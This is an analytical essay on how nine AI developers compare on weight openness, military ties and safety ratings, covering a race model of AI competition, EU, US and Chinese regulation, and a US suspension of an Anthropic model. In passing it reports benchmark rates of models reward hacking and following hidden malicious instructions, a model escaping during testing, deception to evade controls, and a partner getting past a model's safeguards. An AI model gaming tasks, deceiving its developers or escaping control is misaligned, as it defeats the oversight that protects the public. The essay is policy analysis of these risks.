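The three ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its reviewers do their own scoring. The Institute also relies on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. The three ratings' agreement that Anthropic leads is therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide. AI Lab Watch is also getting old. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, while SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

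Fixed criteria make a rating easier to check, but applying them still takes judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes six quality tiers and weights all its criteria equally, although it states that they are unlikely to be equally important. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can give more weight to what matters most, but readers can't see the weights they used.

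### Military use and disclosure inside the score

The top three AGI developers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index are also the top three in this safety index, but some of that match comes from counting disclosure twice. A sixth of the safety score comes directly from the Information Sharing domain, and disclosure also affects the other domains because reviewers depend on what companies publish.

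Releasing weights can also affect the score. One Current Harms indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once people can download it. In winter the institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. This partly supports Mistral, which told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, but open weights don't explain all of its low score. Z.ai and Alibaba also release weights and got a C- for Current Harms, and Mistral could publish a safety framework while still releasing weights.

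Military use became one of the nine Current Harms indicators in July. With equal weights it would make up about 2% of the overall score, but reviewers could give it more or less. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements" but crediting its limits on domestic surveillance. Anthropic still got the best grade in Current Harms. Under Governance, reviewers also mentioned staff dissent over Google DeepMind's military contracts.

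Removing both Information Sharing and Current Harms reduces the double counting. On the remaining four domains, the converted scores are 2.33 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.75 for Google DeepMind and 1.08 for Meta, with xAI fifth at 0.43. But this also discards the benchmark results and incident record, some of the index's best evidence of conduct. The underlying facts, such as Mistral's work with Helsing and its lack of a safety framework, are better for comparing the three attributes than a score that already combines them.

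## Reading the three attributes together

The table below shows openness, military ties and safety separately for the nine developers, because a single combined rating would hide how the three attributes relate. The second column estimates how the rules of GCRI's 2020 survey would classify each developer on source code, military connections and safety, in that order. The next two columns describe the position in December 2026. The last gives the Future of Life Institute's July score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It uses evidence up to 3 June, so it is older than the other entries.

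| Developer | 2020 rules | Weights released | Closest confirmed military tie | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably yes / yes / active | None | Intelligence analysis on classified networks | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes / yes / active | Weaker models only | Weapons development | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes / yes / active | Weaker models only | Agreement for classified networks | 2.01 (C) |
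| Meta | Yes / yes / active | All but its strongest model | Weapons development | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes / unspecified / active | Strongest models | None | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | Yes / unspecified / active | All but its strongest model | None involving AI models | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes / yes / active | Older models only | Agreement for classified networks | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Yes / unspecified / moderate | Strongest models | None | 0.47 (F) |
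| Mistral | Yes / yes / moderate | Strongest models | Weapons development | 0.33 (F) |

### The developers under the 2020 rules

A developer gets a "yes" for source code if any code from its AGI work can be downloaded. Eight of the nine clearly qualify because each has released at least one model that outsiders can run. Anthropic's case is less certain because it has published research code but no version of Claude, and GCRI accepted that people could disagree about which code counts as AGI work.

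Six of the nine developers have acknowledged military ties, compared with nine of the 72 projects in 2020. The three Chinese developers would be classed as "unspecified". Z.ai and Alibaba have denied particular US allegations, but a classification of "no" requires a general statement that a project doesn't collaborate with armed forces. DeepSeek has not answered the allegations.

Seven developers would count as active on safety because they have a safety framework or a dedicated team. One of them, xAI, would qualify only because of its framework. DeepSeek and Mistral have signed safety commitments, so they would be at least moderate. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of the most advanced AI, but under GCRI's rules, a developer that acknowledges some dangers and dismisses others is still moderate.

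Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI therefore all get the same three classifications. GCRI set a low bar for each category, counting any published code, any military link and any dedicated work on safety. These criteria could distinguish projects when few met them, but nearly every large developer now meets all three.

The nature of military connections has also changed. Eight of the nine projects with military connections in 2020 had a stated goal of advancing knowledge, and GCRI concluded that this goal came from the researchers and their institutions, not from the armed forces. The six connected developers today supply working models to armed forces or help build military equipment.

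The shares of developers with military ties, 13% in GCRI's sample and 67% in the institute's, are not directly comparable, because GCRI tried to list every project that openly pursued AGI, however small, while the institute selects a few companies with leading models. The three developers in both samples, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, were all "unspecified" in 2020 and now have acknowledged military ties. This is good evidence of change at those companies, but it doesn't show how common military ties have become among AGI developers in general.

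### What the finer scales separate

The finer scales distinguish the developers much better. OpenAI and xAI, for example, have the same classifications under the 2020 rules but differ by 1.63 points on safety.

Rank correlation can show whether the attributes are related. It is 1 if the developers rank in the same order on two measures, −1 if the order is reversed, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table compares five measures with the safety scores. For military ties, it treats an agreement for classified networks as equal to intelligence analysis and puts the three Chinese developers lowest.

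| Measure | Rank correlation with safety score |
|---|---|
| Answered the institute's survey | 0.87 |
| Transparency score in 2025 (eight developers) | 0.79 |
| American owner | 0.69 |
| Closeness of military ties to the use of force | 0.21 |
| Openness of weights | −0.75 |

Developers that release their strongest weights tend to have low safety scores. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai average 0.56, while the other six average 1.63.

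Military ties show no such pattern. The three developers involved in weapons development, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, average 1.31, almost the same as the other six, which average 1.26. The three rank second, fourth and last. The correlation is weak (0.21) and unstable, because it rises to 0.60 if Mistral is left out. The Chinese developers' low position is also uncertain, since China's government publishes much less about its military suppliers than the US government does.

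### Other explanations for the pattern

One of the institute's indicators covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, so the scoring itself could directly link openness to the safety score. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers gave the indicators equal weight, the difference between an A and an F on it would change the overall score by only 0.07 points, compared with a gap of 1.07 points between the two groups.

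Country is harder to separate from openness. All three developers that release their strongest weights are outside the United States. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max became public only in November, long after the reviewers had graded the company. If Alibaba is classified by Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it released, the open group becomes identical to the non-American group, and no calculation could show whether openness or country matters.

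National regulation doesn't explain the ranking well either. The Future of Life Institute describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral came last. xAI, an American company, scored 0.65, almost exactly the average of the four developers outside the United States.

Resources and model capability may affect both openness and safety scores. A company with a weaker model has less revenue to spend on testing and more to gain from giving its weights away. Its model may also have fewer dangerous capabilities to test for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most capable models and the highest safety scores, which fits this explanation. But xAI, Meta and Alibaba all belong to very large companies and score much lower, so money makes thorough safety work possible but doesn't guarantee it.

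The strongest correlation in the table is with answering the survey, at 0.87, the highest value this calculation can give when five developers answer and four do not. But answering can raise a company's score by giving reviewers more evidence. The correlation with transparency has the same problem. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a transparency score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

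Testing the models themselves depends less on what developers disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks compiled by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, but xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), which are both closed, also did badly.

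Google did best on another test, which hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. Gemini 4 Argon followed such instructions within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so disclosure probably doesn't fully explain their developers' low safety scores. Google's results show that a developer can do very well on one danger and badly on another, at least with different models.

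Ai2 is a counterexample to the link between openness and neglect of safety, because outsiders can examine its work far more closely than that of any of the nine developers the institute grades. Since the institute doesn't grade Ai2, the correlation applies to commercial developers that release weights, not to open development in general. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also show that a company can check for misuse before releasing weights. xAI, by contrast, keeps its main model closed and still has one of the lowest scores.

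### What nine cases can support

xAI keeps its best model closed and still got a failing grade, which is enough to disprove a rule that closed developers always get good grades. OpenAI helps develop weapons and got one of the highest grades, so military work doesn't always go with a bad one. The table also describes the leading developers reasonably well, because it covers most of them.

Nine cases can't show whether a developer would become safer if it stopped releasing weights. Openness overlaps with nationality, money, capability and willingness to answer surveys, and there are too few developers to separate their effects. Following one company over time could help, but only if little else changes. Meta kept its new flagship closed in April 2026, and its safety score rose by 0.22, but its new framework and its survey answers could explain the rise just as well.

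### A model of an AI race

The developers also affect one another. A company may do less testing because a competitor is close behind, and a table that lists companies separately can't show that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of this problem. A later version influenced GCRI's choice of attributes.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

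The winner's level of safety equals the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum ability μ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is 1, the largest possible advantage in skill equals the advantage of dropping every precaution. When μ is much larger, the most skilled team usually wins, and skimping on safety helps little.

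Suppose there are five teams, e is 0.5, μ is 1 and nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Every team has chosen a safety level of 0.4, and one of them considers lowering it by 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of a rival is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the team, so it gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.
- If it was going to win anyway, the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher. It had a one in five chance of winning, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

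The gain and the loss cancel out, so this is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In this case, the general formula for safety is μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Here it gives 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with μ set to 1.

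| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility always raises the risk of disaster. In these examples, having more teams also raises it, with one exception. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can lower the risk, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win against many competitors. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

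The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team has reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it knows a rival is close. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a lead of 0.1 with e at 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.2. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

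### Openness and military rivalry in the model

Publishing weights and methods could affect almost every part of the model. It lets more teams compete, reveals what the publisher can do and narrows the differences in skill by helping weaker teams catch up. In the five-team example, halving the range of skill, μ, from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 60% to 80%.

But openness can also build trust. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce hostility. If nobody knows how able any team is, halving both μ and e in the formula leaves the risk unchanged. Openness therefore helps only if it reduces hostility faster than it narrows the leader's advantage, and nobody has measured either effect.

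The result about ignorance concerns what teams know about ability, so it isn't an argument for hiding safety practices. If developers agreed to take more precautions, they would need a way to check that the others were complying, and disclosing safety practices could provide one.

Military rivalry mostly affects hostility. A government that fears an adversary will use AI to dominate it may see that adversary's success as nearly as bad as a disaster, which puts its hostility, e, close to 1. In 2020, GCRI found that the United States took part in six of the nine AGI projects that involved China, and thought the two countries' relationship looked more cooperative than competitive. US trade restrictions and accusations about military work suggest that hostility is higher now.

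Military contracts don't raise hostility equally among all developers. Google, for example, profits from Anthropic's success, even though both have supplied the Pentagon. The Pentagon may also raise the risk by buying from many companies and so helping more teams stay in the race.

Real developers are probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's ability, because they publish test results and sell their AI systems to one another's staff. The leaders are also close in ability. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of general ability and trails it by three points on another index. The model predicts very little safety when the lead is that small and hostility is high.

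Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this result gradually, each lowering its precautions a little in response to the others. The leading developers fit that description when they made their pause pledges depend on competitors. The model also helps explain why the companies' public calls for a pause in 2026 came with so many conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, they proposed to pause only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. None promised to stop first. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a limited exception, and a team in the model would have no reason to delay in this way.

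### Objections to the model

The model has a single race with one winner, after which either everything goes well or there is a disaster. AI companies instead release one system after another. Several had accidents in 2026 and then changed their practices, but a team in the model has no chance to do so after a disaster. The model also leaves out disasters that losing teams might cause.

Another objection is that safety and speed are not always opposed. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, argues that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. A company is unlikely to sell many coding agents if they often delete customers' files. This gives developers a reason to prevent common failures, but much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that customers have never seen.

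Armstrong and colleagues also make the unrealistic assumption that every level of ability up to the maximum is equally likely. GCRI found that the largest projects in 2020 had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Most of the 72 projects had little chance of winning, so it would be wrong to put them all into the formula. The nine developers in the table are a better starting point, although some may also be too far behind to affect the leaders' choices.

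Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be refined, for example with different levels of hostility between different teams or uncertain information about ability. Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so the percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

The LessWrong reader also suggests adding a government regulator, which in the simplest version sets a minimum level of safety for everyone. With five teams, e at 0.5, μ at 1 and nobody aware of any team's ability, a minimum of 0.8 would reduce the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. The teams would all want to take fewer precautions, but none could gain an advantage by doing so. If one team were outside the regulator's reach, it could lower its safety and win more often.

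## How laws and government purchasers treat the differences

No real government can set one minimum level of safety for every developer the way the regulator in the race model does. Separate rules cover openness, military ties and safety practice in Europe, the United States and China, so a developer can face strict rules on one and hardly any on another.

| Attribute | European Union | United States | China |
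|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Fewer duties for open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk | No general federal rule on publishing weights | Rules apply to public services, whether the weights are open or closed |
| Military ties | The AI Act excludes purely military systems | Purchasing terms, Pentagon policy and trade blacklists | Little public information |
| Safety practice | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | State laws and a voluntary accord | Security assessments for public chatbots |

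### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that a qualifying developer from outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there.

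DeepSeek's permissive licences would probably meet this test. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't, because of its limits on larger businesses. But the Act requires much less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does, so a model can qualify for the legal relief without meeting that definition.

A developer loses the relief if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence isn't enough to excuse such a model. This makes sense, because publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. The duty to protect the model is poorly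 suited to open developers, though, because anyone can already download the weights for free.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not listed as signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

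Mistral signed the safety chapter, but the Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework from the company by June. These facts are compatible because the code calls for developers of the most powerful models to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but doesn't always require them to publish the full text.

### Military systems

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police also use an army's system for analysing photographs, their use comes under the Act. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to European businesses and to an army still has duties under the Act for the commercial model. But a version built only for a defence ministry could fall outside the Act.

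The EU's reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of its member states, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. Under the laws of war, armed forces must distinguish civilians from military targets, take feasible steps to verify a target, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. Countries that have joined a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims must also check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States hasn't joined, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

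The laws of war mainly bind states and the people who fight for them. After the Minab strike, for example, the UN mission accused the United States of recklessness. A software supplier might be liable under criminal or civil law if it knowingly helped with a crime, but the laws of war don't require it to publish a safety framework or test its model for outdated targets.

The US government treats Chinese developers' military ties as a trade matter, though not always consistently. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Alibaba is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Yet by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba. None of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then.

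### Safety duties in California and New York

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act fill part of the gap. The table compares the main duties these laws place on large developers with the EU's rules for models that pose systemic risk.

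| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Presumed above 10^25 training calculations | More than 10^26 calculations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same as California's |
| Safety framework | The code of practice calls for one | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
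| Outside audits | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Not required | Not required |
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California requires each company to follow the framework it publishes, but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards in it. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause pledge in February.

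If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion. California's $1 million fine equals less than eight minutes of that revenue, so the state's law relies much more on publicity than on the fine.

California's incident-reporting rules also leave out some serious events. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies caused none of these, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have had to report them. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

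Congress may change the relationship between state and federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from setting their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of the two, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues add that her version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

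The administration has tried to limit state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor would go beyond what California and New York require, but the accord has no legal force, so the government can't fine a company under it for appointing a weak auditor or none.

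China can stop a public chatbot that fails its security assessment, a stronger power than California has. But the chatbot rules don't apply to model weights that people download abroad. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

### Enforcement in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

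Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and stresses that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The requests do not seem to have led to any fines by early December.

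### A closed American developer with defence contracts

OpenAI is a useful example of how these rules work together because it sells closed models in Europe, is large enough to face California's full duties and supplies the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI's commercial models get a fair amount of supervision. California requires the company to follow its published framework, and Europe requires it to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents their agents caused, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

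Models still in testing get much less oversight. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. If so, the law would apply to an escaped model only after it may have already caused harm. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, although the state can't order a company to stop a test.

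The AI Act and California's law cover even less of OpenAI's work on classified networks, so the company's most dangerous work may have the fewest outside supervisors. The AI Act excludes systems built only for the Pentagon. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so OpenAI doesn't have to assess such risks from the Pentagon's lawful use of its models. Oversight is left to the Pentagon's own reviewers, Congress and the courts, and the Pentagon has told Congress very little about the contracts.

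### A Chinese developer with downloadable weights

DeepSeek's duties in Europe depend heavily on how much computing power it used for training, which can be estimated with a standard formula:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 was among the strongest open models of its time, so a company that trains efficiently can produce a leading model that is not presumed to pose systemic risk.

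EU law would require DeepSeek to provide a copyright policy and a training summary for such a model, but not to run safety tests. The Commission can declare that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk because of its abilities. If it did so for a DeepSeek model, the company would have to test the model, reduce its risks and appoint a representative in the EU.

Enforcing this would be hard. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission might struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission could also restrict the model's distribution and press European websites to remove it, but it couldn't recall existing copies.

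People who alter the model are also mostly exempt from a developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on those duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the altered model for a cyberattack, but prosecutors have to identify the attacker to enforce it.

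California's law does little to fill the gap. Even if DeepSeek trains a much larger model, the law's full duties will apply only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and a developer that gives its weights away may not earn that much. China supervises DeepSeek's public chatbot at home, but not a German company that runs the weights on its own computers. DeepSeek thus escapes oversight because it loses control of its models when it releases them, whereas OpenAI does so mainly through secrecy.

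### What the Pentagon can demand as a customer

A government can also influence AI companies by deciding what to buy. In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Pentagon told officials to add an "any lawful use" term to contracts within 180 days, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026). The Pentagon also wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

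This term works much like a rule for companies that want defence contracts, although Congress never voted on it. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues that refusing a supplier's terms is an ordinary purchasing decision, because either side can walk away, but that Hegseth's threats against Anthropic were coercion. The distinction is sound, but a buyer as large as the Pentagon can change an industry's terms without threatening anyone.

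Rosen thinks neither side should settle these limits by contract. A company's usage policy can disappear at the next negotiation, and the public usually can't read it. A law would apply to every supplier and bind the Pentagon too. In March, however, a House committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment responding to the dispute, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

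The annual defence bill is Congress's next opportunity to legislate on military AI. The version the House passed in July would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate committee's version would allow a new military command for autonomous systems and promote wider use of AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also lists a proposed ban on training commercial models with government data.

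These measures would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster and learn from its mistakes, but none would determine which limits a supplier may insist on. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final text in late November.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first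 known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

The government acted after a partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it probably didn't raise the problem to hurt the company.

Anthropic said the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any such trick (*US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*). It also said the government had not explained its concern in detail. The government later let selected organisations use Mythos, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed.

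The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. The government therefore sought to restrict both companies, through a request to OpenAI and an order to Anthropic.

### Whether this power enforces caution or punishes it

The suspension is the best evidence that government power outside safety law can enforce caution. It took a model off the market within days, whereas California's law would have required little more than disclosure. Anthropic objected to the order, although it had recently called for governments to be able to pause dangerous systems. Such a power is useful only if it also works when the developer disagrees.

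A large buyer could also enforce caution. The Pentagon could refuse any model that had not been independently tested or that failed to show how old its intelligence data was. Every supplier that wanted the contract would then have to improve.

In February, the government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. The courts have blocked only part of that punishment. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the affair made contractors cautious about the company and raised concerns about American innovation, but also brought a surge in public use of Claude. Other suppliers can see that they may lose government business if they insist on limits.

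The suspension may also have discouraged companies from looking for faults. Fable was the version with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic lost sales because a partner tested them and found a weakness. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the order removed Fable while leaving models with weaker safeguards available. The same problem could also arise in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is reasonable advice, but if regulators act mainly on what companies admit, those that test least will be the least likely to face restrictions.

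Both arguments are partly right, because the government used its power in different ways. The purchasing term pushes suppliers to drop limits, so it penalizes at least one kind of caution. The suspension could have enforced caution if the government had published the weakness it found, the standard it applied and the repair it accepted. It published none of these, so other developers learned that the government could shut down a model, but not how to make one safe enough to keep running.
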